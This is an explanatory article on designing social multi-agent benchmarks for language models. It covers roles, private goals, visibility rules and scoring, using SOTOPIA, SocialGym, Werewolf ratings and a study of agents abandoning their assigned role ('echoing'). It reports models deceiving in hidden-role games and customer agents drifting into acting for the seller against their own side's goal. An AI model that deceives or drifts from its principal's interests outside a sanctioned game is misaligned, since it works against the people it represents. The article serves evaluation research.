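# Designing social multi-agent benchmarks: roles, hidden goals, turn-taking and stopping rules

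## The parts of a social multi-agent benchmark

A social multi-agent benchmark tests an AI model by having it interact with at least one other agent and scoring its conduct or the result it reaches. The interaction may be a negotiation over a price, a party game with secret teams or a conversation with a customer who wants a refund. Most recent benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and researchers now use these models as mediators, negotiators and members of automated teams, so people who rely on them need to know how well they bargain, cooperate or keep a secret.

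Social skill is harder to measure than skill in arithmetic, where each problem has one right answer. The right move in a negotiation depends on what the other side wants, what it knows and how it will react. It also depends on rules that are easy to overlook, such as who speaks first and how long the talks may last. The designer of a benchmark chooses all of these, and each choice can raise or lower a model's score.

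### What fixed questions cannot test

The older method comes from child psychology. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child must say where Sally will look for it. Many benchmarks for language models took over this format to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, write it down in symbols. Given a story $S$, a question $Q$ and a set of options $O$, the model picks

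$$o^* = \arg\max_{o \in O} P(o \mid S, Q),$$

that is, the option it considers most probable, and its score is the share of questions on which that option is correct.

When a benchmark asks a fixed question about a story, the model's answer cannot change the story. In a conversation, the history after $t$ turns is a sequence of utterances $u_1, \ldots, u_t$, some of which the model wrote. If its second remark is clumsy, the partner will reply differently, and the model then has to deal with that reply. A fixed question can therefore test whether a model recognizes a bluff in a story, but not whether it keeps up its own bluff for ten turns or recovers after giving too much away. Gong and colleagues describe this as the difference between a third-person observer and an active participant.

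*From Vision to Interaction* (2026) points out that even with video and images, many newer tests still cast the model as a passive observer. *NICE* (2026) is a text-based test on which models reach higher overall accuracy than a human reference group, and it lists its static format among its limitations.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that people who answer such questions well also act well, but that the same isn't true of language models. If they are right, a test that only asks questions can't replace one that requires the model to act. They had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move, and separately asked the models to predict that move. Llama-2 70B predicted correctly 96.8% of the time, yet it lost 0.97 points per round relative to the best reply. A player choosing at random would lose 1.0, and the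 model would have lost about 0.05 if it had acted on its own predictions. The models tested are old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a model can predict an opponent's moves almost perfectly and still play little better than chance.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks in a simulated household where agents see different rooms, hold private facts and can send only a few messages. It separately scores whether the agents reach the physical goal and whether they can answer questions about what the others know. On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven frontier models completed any task in all three attempts, but they answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average. Success was also rare in single attempts. Gemini-Pro succeeded in 6.7% of them and answered 63.3% of the questions correctly.

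The size of that gap is partly due to how the researchers built the harder half. Of the examples given to their task generator, 90% were tasks that models had already failed, compared with 80% for the standard half. On the standard half, some models had a higher rate for completing tasks than for answering questions. Gemini-Pro, for example, completed 39.2% of its attempts but answered 27.5% of the questions. The study supports the claim that the two scores measure different things, but it does not establish that models always have more knowledge than they can use.

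Gong and colleagues took four training techniques that raise scores on static theory-of-mind tests, applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how the resulting models performed in conversation. No technique brought a statistically significant improvement in mathematics, coding or document editing, but GPT-4o improved modestly in counseling conversations. Getting better at answering questions about stories therefore helps in some interactions and not others, and only interactive tests can show where it helps.

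### Episodes, agents and protocols

An *episode* is one run of an interaction, from the first move to the event that ends it. The *evaluated model* is the model whose competence the benchmark is meant to measure, and a *counterpart* is any other agent in the episode. Counterparts may be simple programs, other language models, simulated users or people. Some benchmarks evaluate every agent, so each one is also a counterpart to the others.

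*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers and tracks the state of the task. A benchmark score reported for a model is therefore always a score for the model and its harness together.

A *role* is the position the benchmark gives an agent, together with its permitted actions, private information and goal. Buyer and seller are roles, as are villager and werewolf. The same model may play one role well and another badly.

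The *protocol* is the set of fixed rules under which the roles interact. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), the paper behind the negotiation benchmark TERMS-Bench, defines a protocol as what fixes the order of moves, the actions agents may take, the release of information and the conditions under which the episode ends. This definition also fits other kinds of interaction.

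### The formal picture

Before the first move of an episode, the benchmark gives each agent some private facts about itself, drawn at random from a known distribution. The agents then act in the order set by the protocol, and each chooses its actions using only what it has seen so far and what it privately knows. The episode ends when a stopping condition is met, and the outcome has a certain value for each agent.

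Game theorists have a standard notation for this, which Zhang and colleagues adopt. For two agents, $A$ (the evaluated model) and $B$ (the counterpart), the environment is

$$\Gamma = (F, T_A, T_B, u_A, u_B, \mu).$$

The set $F$ contains the possible outcomes, including failure to agree ($\perp$). $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of possible *types* for each agent. An agent's type is its private information, such as the lowest price it will take or how urgently it needs a deal. The payoff functions $u_A$ and $u_B$ give the value of each outcome to each agent. The benchmark draws the pair of types from a probability distribution $\mu$, called the prior. With more than two agents, each agent has its own set of types and payoff function, and the prior is a joint distribution over all the agents' types.

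The protocol $\mathcal{P}$ stands beside $\Gamma$. Within it, the evaluated model follows a policy $\pi_A$, a rule that turns the model's situation at round $k$ into an action. That situation has three components: the public history $h_k$, the agent's private information $x_A$, and its belief $b_k$ about the counterpart's type. The counterpart's actual type is not among them. The expected score is then

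$$J(\pi_A;\, \pi_B, \mathcal{P}, \mu) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_A(f)\,],$$

the average payoff over outcomes $f$ when types come from $\mu$ and the two policies meet under $\mathcal{P}$.

A score from an interactive benchmark depends as much on the protocol and the counterparts as on the model. Riemer and colleagues state that, for any number of agents, an agent's best policy is the one that maximizes its expected reward given the policies of the others, so in general no policy is best against all opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses Paper earns a point per round against an opponent who always chooses Rock, but loses a point per round against one who always chooses Scissors. Similarly, two laboratories that report different negotiation scores for the same model may both be right, because they may have used different protocols or counterparts.

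### SOTOPIA and SocialGym

Language-model benchmarks of this type began with SOTOPIA, which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues released in October 2023. Earlier interactive tests mostly dealt with one task, such as persuading someone to donate, while SOTOPIA covers everyday social life. Its 90 scenarios range from bargaining to planning, and its 40 characters each have an occupation, a personality, a set of values and a secret. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote most of this material, and the researchers checked and corrected it.

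Both agents in a SOTOPIA episode read the scenario, but each sees only its own goal. In one scenario, two friends are camping on a cold night with a single blanket, and one friend's goal is to keep it while the other's is to share it. How much an agent knows about the other's character depends on their relationship, and secrets stay hidden even between family members. On each turn, an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action described in text, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when one agent leaves or after 20 turns. The benchmark has 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each, for a total of 450 tasks.

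A judge then reads the episode and scores each agent on seven dimensions. Keeping secrets and obeying rules cannot earn positive scores, because Zhou and colleagues regard them as a baseline.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it acted naturally and in character |
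| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away what it wanted to hide |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether relations with the other agent improved or worsened |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |

The formal model can accommodate this if each agent receives a list of rewards, one for each dimension, instead of a single payoff. The conference version of the paper (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes SOTOPIA as a game of this kind. If an agent wins the blanket but loses the friend, its scores reflect both outcomes.

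People and GPT-4 both served as judges, and they agreed most closely on goal completion. The benchmark tested four models, all since surpassed, and its interactive format revealed a gap that several static language benchmarks had not. Llama-2-70b-chat matched or beat GPT-3.5 on those benchmarks but averaged only 5.38 for goal completion here, against 6.45 for GPT-3.5. Results also depended on a model's partner. In a scenario where two strangers look for a mutual friend, GPT-4 failed because its partner, Llama-2, kept ignoring its questions. On the 20 hardest tasks, GPT-4 scored 4.85 for goal completion when paired with people, while people paired with each other scored 6.15. GPT-4 also bargained naively. As a buyer with a target of 454 dollars, it sometimes opened at exactly 454, so it couldn't raise its offer without missing the target, while human buyers opened at around 400.

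Later work has built on SOTOPIA, as *SocialVeil* (2026) notes. For example, *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) adapts SOTOPIA's interaction loop to larger groups of agents and replaces its open-ended scenarios with 22 games in five families: simple matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, economic games, bluffing games, games with hidden roles such as Werewolves, and games of shifting alliances. The rules decide every outcome, so the main scores don't depend on a judge. Ten models played 4,588 episodes in a tournament that put every model in every role against agents run by the others. Seven were open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All ten are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of how game and role affect a score than of the limits of current AI.

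### A chair for sale

In one of SOTOPIA's scenarios, a seller asks 100 dollars for an antique chair. The seller's private goal is to get 90, and the buyer's is to pay 80. These figures have to be targets rather than firm limits, because no deal would be possible if the buyer refused to pay more than 80 and the seller refused to take less than 90.

A version with firm limits is a better running example because we can calculate the payoffs. The seller lists the chair at 100 dollars, which both sides know. The seller will accept no less than 70 and the buyer will pay no more than 90, and each keeps this limit private. The *bargaining range* is the set of prices both would accept, here 70 to 90. At a price $p$ in this range, the buyer gains $90 - p$ and the seller gains $p - 70$, so every deal creates 20 dollars of value and the price determines how it is split. Without a deal, both gain nothing.

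Suppose the evaluated model is the buyer and uses the same strategy in every negotiation, offering 60 dollars and then raising the offer by 5 after each refusal. A seller who accepts anything from 70 upward takes the third offer, and the buyer gains 20. A seller who has the same limit of 70 but holds out for 85 takes the sixth offer, and the buyer gains 5. If the protocol allows the buyer only five offers, the first result is unchanged, but the second negotiation fails and the buyer gains nothing.

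The limits and the list price, in other words, do not yet make a benchmark. In SocialGym, a designer has to specify for each phase of a game which roles act, which actions are legal, in what order agents move and who sees each message, and must also supply rules for ending the game. Before anyone can run the chair negotiation, its designer faces similar questions, and some more besides:

- Does the evaluated model play the buyer, the seller, or both in separate episodes? Do its instructions tell it to get the best price, or merely to reach a deal?
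- Does each side know that the other has a firm limit, and does it know anything about where that limit might lie?
- Do the limits stay at 70 and 90 in every episode, or does the benchmark draw new ones each time? Do some draws leave no possible deal, so that walking away is the right choice?
- Who plays the other side: a program with a fixed rule, another language model or a person?
- Who makes the first offer? Must the two alternate, or may one of them send several messages in a row?
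- Is a price mentioned in conversation binding, or does an offer count only when the agent submits it in a set form?
- What ends the episode besides acceptance? If there is a limit on turns, do the agents know it, and what does each receive when time runs out?
- Does each agent see the full conversation at every turn? How long may a reply be, and what happens to a reply that the software cannot read?
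- Is the score the money gained, the share of episodes that end in a deal, or a judge's opinion of the conversation, and over how many episodes does the benchmark average it?

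## Roles and private goals

A full role specification states an agent's permitted actions, private information and goal, who wins or loses with it, and what character it plays. The table gives all five parts for the buyer of the chair and for a werewolf in Werewolf, a party game in which a few secret werewolves try to outlast a village.

| Part of the role | Buyer of the chair | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
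| Actions | Offer, accept, refuse, leave | Argue and vote by day, choose a victim by night |
| Knowledge | The list price of 100 dollars and its own limit of 90 | Who the other werewolf is |
| Goal | Gain as much as possible | Become as numerous as the villagers |
| Team | None | The other werewolf |
| Persona | Perhaps a student furnishing a room | A name and a place in the village |

In SocialGym, He and colleagues attach the goal and any secret to the role rather than to the model. At each turn, the software fills in a template with the player's name, a description of the game, the role's goal and secret, the messages the player may see and the actions it may take. Any model can therefore play any role, and two models playing the same role start with the same instructions.

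A goal can be written as a sentence or as a scoring rule. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one model book a hotel room from another and gave the customer a private scoring rule. The customer earned a point for every dollar below a budget of $150 a night and lost a point for every dollar above it. Wi-Fi was worth 5 points, and breakfast and late checkout were worth 3 each. Under its own rule, the hotel earned 10 points for any booking and a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit.

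Designers also decide whether an agent knows which side it is on. In Undercover, one of SocialGym's games, four players hold one secret word and two hold a related one, such as telescope and microscope, and no player is told which group they are in. A player in the minority has to work this out from the others' descriptions and then start describing the majority's word. Of the ten models, only GPT-5-mini did so. The group voted out 19% of the players who made this switch in the first round, compared with 37% of those who kept describing their own word.

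Giving agents more information about their team does not always help them. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 games in which three players share a word and a fourth has a related one. Team-aware play did worse than team-blind play.

A persona can conflict with the agent's goal. If the buyer of the chair is also a generous person who dislikes haggling, a model that pays 88 dollars may be playing the persona well while bargaining badly, and the score can't show whether it was trying to stay in character or get a low price. A test of bargaining therefore works better with a minimal persona.

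### Deceiving and detecting

The two sides of a hidden-role game need different skills. The majority has to find its opponents and agree on what to do about them, while the minority has to pursue its aim without being identified. For this reason, He and colleagues give each model a separate Elo rating for each side, which estimates its relative strength from wins and losses against other players.

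In Resistance, five players choose teams for a series of missions, and the Spies among them try to join the teams and make the missions fail. GPT-5-mini has the highest Resistance-side rating of the ten models, 1296, but its Spy rating of 1076 is near the middle. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, has the lowest Resistance-side rating, 603, but a Spy rating of 1050. The gap between the two models is therefore 693 points on the Resistance side but only 26 as Spies.

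How they played on the Resistance side explains much of this. A randomly chosen team contains a Spy 79% of the time. Teams chosen by GPT-5-mini contained one 43% of the time, while those chosen by Qwen2.5-3B contained one 78% of the time, about what chance would give. Qwen2.5-3B was also more likely to approve a proposed team with a Spy (22%) than one without (7%).

A single rating for Resistance would place Qwen2.5-3B near the bottom, even though it is competitive as a Spy. Across ten models and six hidden-role games, a model's ratings in its two roles differ by more than 100 points in 37 of the 60 cases, and the median gap is 190.

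Some of that gap can come from the rules, because one side of a game may simply be easier to win with. To measure this, He and colleagues had every player choose its moves at random and calculated the same gap. Subtracting it from a model's gap leaves the part that the rules alone do not explain:

$$\text{adjusted gap} = (E_{\text{minority}} - E_{\text{majority}})_{\text{model}} - (E_{\text{minority}} - E_{\text{majority}})_{\text{random}}.$$

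Resistance is balanced under random play, so the gaps of −220 for GPT-5-mini and +447 for Qwen2.5-3B come from the models. In Chameleon, one player tries to hide that it doesn't know a word the others share, and all ten models rate higher in that role. But random play gives the role an advantage of 200 points, and the models add only 138 on average. In Spyfall, correcting for random play reverses the conclusion. The Spy has to hide that it doesn't know the shared location, and every model rates lower as the Spy than on the other side. Random players do even worse as the Spy, so the models reduce the game's built-in handicap by 169 points on average.

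Random play shows how balanced the rules are for unskilled players, and the balance may shift when the players are skilled. He and colleagues also had each model play Werewolf against itself. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 37% of these games and GPT-4o's 40%, while the werewolves of the other eight models won between 50% and 90%. Against other models in the tournament, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89%. To tell whether a game is fair at a given level of skill, a designer needs self-play as well as a random baseline.

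Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, runs a Werewolf benchmark that also rates the two roles separately. Each game has six players, two of them werewolves. One model controls the wolves and another controls the village. The players first elect a mayor, who breaks ties. In the first round, each pair of the seven models played ten games, with each model taking both sides.

| Model | Elo as werewolf | Elo as villager |
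|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 1091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1107 | 1239 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1077 | 1274 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 1030 |

Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score almost the same as werewolves but are 269 points apart as villagers. Each pair of models played about five games per side, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. Six of the ten models that Foaster has rated, including later additions, do better as villagers. In SocialGym's version of Werewolf, eight of ten models do better as werewolves. The two benchmarks use different models, and Foaster's election gives villagers some evidence before the first night. A general claim such as "models are better at deceiving than at detecting" can therefore depend on which models play and on one extra rule.

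Foaster also measures how well a model performs its role. For werewolves, it counts how often the village eliminates one of its own by day. With GPT-5 as the wolves, this happened on about 93% of both first and second days. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure fell from about 60% on the first day to 44% on the second, as evidence accumulated. For villagers, it counts the games in which they eliminate their own Seer or Witch, the two players with special powers. A win rate alone would not show whether a model lost as a werewolf because it failed to mislead anyone on the first day or because the villagers stopped believing it on the second.

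### What counts as winning

Even when two agents have the same actions and information, the right move can depend on one phrase in the goal. In SocialGym's Bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split 10 tokens, over ten rounds, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything from that split. Whoever ends with more tokens wins. Suppose an offer leaves the responder $x$ tokens. Accepting it raises the responder's total by $x$ and changes its lead over the proposer by

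$$x - (10 - x) = 2x - 10.$$

Accepting any offer from 1 to 4 tokens raises a player's total but shrinks its lead. The player therefore has a reason to accept if it wants to gain as many tokens as possible, and a reason to refuse if it wants to finish ahead.

GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. Across the ten models, those that accepted more of these offers tended to win less often (rank correlation −0.57). GPT-5-mini was making a mistake if the goal is to finish ahead. If the goal is to collect tokens, accepting is clearly right in the last round and debatable before that, since refusing gives up a few tokens now but may bring better offers later.

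Sheriff of Nottingham poses the same problem with four players. Merchants carry goods past a Sheriff, who can inspect a bag or let it through, and a merchant may offer a bribe. Contraband was in 85% of the bags with a bribe and 29% of those without, so a bribe was a strong sign of smuggling. Yet GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of the bags with a bribe and 36% of those without, and GPT-4o inspected 29% and 69% respectively.

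Taking bribes makes sense for a Sheriff that wants gold, since a paid bribe brought in 3.96 gold on average and an inspection 3.16. But the game ranks players by their gold, and a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the Sheriff. Taking the bribe therefore puts the Sheriff slightly further ahead of the other two merchants but well behind the one who paid.

Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, ranks first in this game. It inspected 84% of the bags with a bribe and 79% of those without, and it almost never smuggled as a merchant. This looks more like a fixed habit that happens to suit the ranking rule than insight into the rule. The high score shows that the habit works against these opponents. Testing whether the model can adapt would require changing its goal, for example by telling it to collect as much gold as possible and seeing whether it starts taking bribes.

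He and colleagues conclude that models differ in how they weigh their own payoff against their standing. Readers can't judge whether favoring either one is an error without knowing what goal the models were given, and the paper does not print the goal text that players saw in these two games. Taking bribes would be consistent with the goal "collect as much gold as you can", but it would be poor play if the goal were "finish with the most gold".

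In the chair example, the buyer's best choice depends on its goal. With limits of 90 and 70, the buyer's lead over the seller at a price $p$ is $(90 - p) - (p - 70) = 160 - 2p$. At 84 dollars the buyer gains 6 and the seller 14. A buyer whose goal is the largest gain should accept this price unless it expects a better one. A buyer whose goal is to beat the seller should walk away, because the two finish level if there is no deal. If both sides have the goal of finishing ahead, 80 dollars is the only price that neither has a reason to refuse. A buyer told only to reach a deal succeeds even at 90, where it gains nothing.

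### Agents that take over the other side's role

All of this assumes that an agent keeps pursuing the goal in its instructions. Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce studied conversations in which an agent instead begins to talk and act like its counterpart, which they call echoing. In one conversation, the agent playing the customer confirmed its own hotel booking and said it looked forward to welcoming the hotel's agent. In another, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was supposed to buy battery cells but wrote a sales proposal offering 100,000 at $3.20 each.

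The experiment paired 22 customer configurations with 3 seller configurations in car sales, hotel booking and supply purchasing, and the researchers added medical consultations for comparison. Each agent had private instructions and tools, and the agents shared only their messages. A conversation ended when the agents completed the task or had each taken about 12 turns. GPT-4o then read the transcripts of more than 2,500 completed conversations and marked whether an agent had left its role and, if so, which agent and in which message.

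Echoing rates in the three commercial settings ran from about 5% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates between 64% and 73% in all three settings. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply purchases, and GPT-5's rates stayed between 2% and 10%. Models that reason before answering averaged 32.8%, against 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Models playing customers left their role more often than those playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train models mostly to serve customers and rarely to act as them.

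The echoing rates depend on the judge. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of 150 conversations, but when four models judged the same sample, they marked between 28.0% and 46.2% of it as echoing. GPT-4o gave the lowest figure, so the published rates may be too low.

The wording of the roles may also have contributed. The instructions call the buyer a "customer agent", which could also describe an employee who serves customers. In the hotel setting, they also say the buyer has "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", a power that hotels have and guests don't. The researchers tried three descriptions of the customer's identity, the most explicit of which stated that the customer was not responsible for the hotel's success. Echoing persisted, which they take as evidence that it is not merely a prompting problem. But all three versions kept the line about pricing, so the comparison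 can't rule out that this line contributed to the echoing. Rates were mostly lower in the medical setting, where "doctor" and "patient" are hard to confuse, although Llama-3.1-8B echoed in 30% of consultations and 11.5% of commercial conversations.

Conversation length seems to matter too. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work by Li and colleagues that found models drifting from their instructions within eight rounds. One explanation is that the role description makes up a shrinking share of the model's input as the conversation grows. This doesn't explain every case, because in the rare cases when GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed, they did so around turns 3 and 4. *SPASM* (2026) suggests instead that the labels in a conversation's history may not match an agent's point of view, so the agent treats its partner's messages as text it should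 continue. Once one agent slips, the error can spread because the other agent reads its messages. *SPASM* proposes rewriting the history for each agent so that it always distinguishes "self" from "partner".

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried two remedies besides better descriptions. The first added reminders of the agent's identity to its earlier messages, but agents copied the reminders into their replies and kept echoing. The second worked better. It required each reply to have one field naming the agent's role and another holding the message, and passed on only the message. Echoing fell to 9%, but that figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The Gemini models, including the one that echoed most, were left out because they could not combine tools with this reply format.

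Giving every model a role field changes what a benchmark measures. The field removes a distraction when the aim is to compare bargaining skill, but it hides relevant failures when the aim is to test whether a model can represent a customer without help.

### Telling a lost role from poor strategy

The outcome of an episode does not show whether an agent kept its role. About 93% of conversations in the echoing study ended in a completed task, and the researchers looked for echoing only among these. In one hotel booking, late checkout would have added 20 dollars to the price. The customer replied like a receptionist, asking whether it could help with anything else, and the booking went through with the extra charge. Under the customer's scoring rule, late checkout adds 3 points and the 20-dollar charge subtracts 20, so the customer ended 17 points worse off.

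In a car sale, the dealer asked 35,500 dollars for a car and 500 more for a backup camera. The customer replied as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera for 35,000 dollars in total, and the dealer agreed. The customer had slipped out of its role but still paid 1,000 dollars less than the dealer had asked.

A benchmark therefore needs separate measures of how good the deal is and whether each agent stays in its role. Shekkizhar and colleagues told their human reviewers to look only for words, views or aims that belonged to the other side and to ignore how the negotiation turned out. In the chair negotiation, a buyer who opens at 88 dollars is bargaining badly but is still acting as a buyer, whereas one who says it can let the chair go for 75 is speaking as the seller. Role changes are even easier to check in actions than in speech. If only the seller may submit a sale, any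 attempt by the buyer to submit one will be on record, so no judge is needed to detect it.

*ATC* (2026) proposes a method for keeping agents in their roles. It separately measures how far a turn departs from the assigned role, how far it moves into another agent's role, whether it contains a kind of statement the role does not allow, and whether it breaks the role's rules. A rating based on wins and losses would mix these together. In a pilot analysis, departure from one's own role and movement into another's were strongly correlated (0.76). Agents that drifted were often taking over another agent's function, which one would not expect from weak play alone.

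Hidden-role games make the problem harder, since a werewolf is supposed to sound like a villager. In SocialGym, when playing as a werewolf, Qwen3-1.7B cast 36% of its daytime votes against its living partner, while GPT-5-mini never did. Such a vote may be a deliberate sacrifice or confusion. Foaster records private reasoning alongside public statements, which helps to distinguish the two. In one game, two Kimi-K2 werewolves voted against each other, and the survivor reasoned that the vote would make it look like a loyal villager. But such records are not always reliable. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that written reasoning often seemed to justify a decision after the fact, and that it rarely included any check on which role the agent was playing.

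### Precise goals and open ones

With a goal like "finish with the most tokens", anyone can compute the score and get the same answer. But many social situations don't have such a goal. He et al. acknowledge that settling a disagreement or building trust over time has no clear winning condition, and that success in their games may not carry over to dealings with people.

The hotel customer's scoring rule lies somewhere in between. It combines several preferences, but every trade-off can still be computed. Breakfast, for example, is worth exactly 3 dollars, so a model that pays 5 for it has made a mistake. Real guests seldom know their preferences this precisely, so an assistant booking for them would have to ask or guess. A benchmark that supplies the numbers doesn't test that part of the job.

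Open goals bring it back, but they make failures harder to identify. In the medical consultations, a patient who discusses what a blood sugar reading means may have slipped into the doctor's role or may just be taking an active part. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that such collaboration can look like a loss of role. Judges have to decide where collaboration ends and loss of role begins, and they will disagree.

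When goals conflict, it matters whether the designer ranks them. The hotel's instructions said that customer satisfaction was important but that profit was the goal, which told the model to choose profit when it couldn't have both. Without that ranking, one model might give a discount and another might refuse, and both would be following their instructions. Their scores would then reflect each model's preferences rather than its bargaining skill.

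Telling the buyer to stay on good terms with the seller, as well as to pay as little as possible for the chair, makes the task more like buying furniture from a neighbor. The designer would then have to report the price and the state of the relationship separately, because unless the instructions say how much the relationship is worth, a buyer who pays 85 dollars and stays on good terms is not a worse negotiator than one who pays 72 dollars and ruins the relationship.

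## What each agent is allowed to see

In the chair negotiation, the buyer's limit of 90 dollars and the seller's limit of 70 are private, so each side has to estimate the other's limit from its offers. This is an *information asymmetry*, which means that agents in the same episode know different things. A designer controls it by giving agents private facts at the start and by setting a *visibility rule*, which determines which agents receive each new message.

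With only two agents, the visibility rule hardly matters, because each hears everything the other says. Suppose a second buyer joins, with a limit of 78 dollars. If everyone hears every offer, the first buyer can stop bidding at about 79 dollars, once its rival drops out. If the seller takes offers in private, the first buyer has to guess how high its rival will go, and the seller can pretend to have a better offer. A model could do well under one rule and badly under the other.

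### How a message reaches an agent

In SocialGym, each phase of a game has one of three scopes, which determines who receives what a player says. In a public phase, such as the daytime discussion in Werewolf, all living players receive it. In a team phase, such as the werewolves' night vote on a victim, only the speaker's side receives it. In a private phase, only the speaker does. The environment, which is the software that runs the game, also sends messages such as role cards and vote results. These go to everyone unless the environment attaches a list of receivers.

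He and colleagues give the full procedure. Take a message from a sender $u$, in a phase with a given scope, possibly with a receiver list $R$. The software goes through the agents one at a time, and for each agent $a$ the first line that applies settles the matter:

$$
a \text{ receives the message} \iff
\begin{cases}
a \in R & \text{if there is a receiver list} \\
\text{true} & \text{if } u \text{ is the environment} \\
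\text{true} & \text{if the scope is public} \\
\text{team}(a) = \text{team}(u) & \text{if the scope is team} \\
a = u & \text{if the scope is private}
\end{cases}
$$

If an agent is allowed to see a message, the software adds it to that agent's buffer, a private store of waiting messages. When the agent's turn comes, the software moves the buffer's contents into the agent's prompt. No agent holds the complete record of the game, so none can accidentally read a message meant for another player.

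A night and morning in Werewolf might produce these messages:

| Message | Line that applies | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A werewolf votes to kill Anna | Team scope | Both werewolves |
| The Seer chooses to inspect Ben | Private scope | The Seer |
| The environment reports that Ben is a werewolf | Receiver list naming the Seer | The Seer |
| The environment announces Anna's death | Environment, no list | Everyone |
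| The Seer accuses Ben in the discussion | Public scope | All living players |

The third message shows a weakness in this design. It comes from the environment, whose messages go to everyone by default, so a programmer who forgot the receiver list would reveal Ben's role to the whole village. If the default were to send these messages to nobody, the same mistake would produce a missing message instead of a leak.

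Changing who can see what players say in a single phase can change the results a great deal. He et al. played 270 Werewolf games in three versions, keeping the models, roles and starting positions the same. The werewolves won 56% of the games with the usual public discussion and 73% with no discussion. In the third version, players wrote down their reasoning privately instead of speaking, and the werewolves won 69%. Private reasoning therefore recovered only 4 of the 17 percentage points that the village lost without discussion, so most of the value of discussion came from what players told each other.

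Much of the value of discussion came from the Seer. Without discussion, the Seer still cast 60% of its votes for a werewolf, but it couldn't share what it had learned, and the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as voting at random. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without. Removing discussion affected Resistance less because players can still learn from team proposals, votes and mission results. The Spies' win rate rose from 59% to 70%.

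### One writer or separate agents

Many early simulations had no visibility rule. One language model wrote the whole conversation and could see every character's goal. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects scores. They ran SOTOPIA's scenarios in three modes with GPT-3.5 and the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B. Each model completed 450 simulations per mode, one for every SOTOPIA task, and GPT-4 scored goal completion from 0 to 10.

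| Mode | Who writes, and with what information | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | One model writes both parts and sees everything | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Mindreaders | Separate agents, each of which can also read the other's goal | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Agents | Separate agents, each of which sees only its own goal | 6.95 | 7.49 |

In Script mode, the writer knows more than an agent in Agents mode and also controls both characters. Mindreaders mode changes only the information, by letting each agent read the other's goal. For Mixtral, this closed 0.81 of the 0.91-point gap between Agents and Script. For GPT-3.5, it closed only 0.50 of 1.49 points, so most of that model's advantage in Script mode seems to have come from having a single author. A negotiation benchmark can similarly reveal a counterpart's type to find out why a model fails.

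The results also depended on the type of task. In the cooperative task, two strangers each have a list of friends and try to find one they share. Mindreaders did about as well as Script here, and both did clearly better than Agents, since anyone who can read both lists can see the answer. In a competitive task based on Craigslist, the classified-ads site, a buyer and a seller bargain toward different target prices. Mindreaders did significantly worse than Script on this task. An agent that knows what the other side wants still has no reason to concede it, while a single writer can have one character give in. Scripts ended in a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents.

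Zhou and colleagues then asked whether a model could learn social skills from these smooth conversations. They had GPT-3.5 write scripts for 269 new scenarios, trained the same model on 1,252 of those scripts, and tested it in Agents mode again. Its average score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, still below the 8.44 it reached when writing scripts. Most of the improvement came in bargaining scenarios, where the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 30% to 93%. The researchers think the model had mainly learned to be agreeable, which raises the score without improving how well it bargains.

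Training barely helped on the cooperative task. In the scripts, the mutual friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. In one example, Jacob is on both strangers' lists, and the writer, who can see this, has one stranger ask about him almost at once. A model trained on such scripts learns to try names early, but in Agents mode it can't see which name is on both lists.

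Both models are long out of date, so these scores don't describe current models. The design of the comparison is still useful, and so is the accompanying recommendation that every published simulation should state what each agent could see. Papers often left this out. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of Generative Agents, a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town, to discover that an early version had one model write both sides of a conversation.

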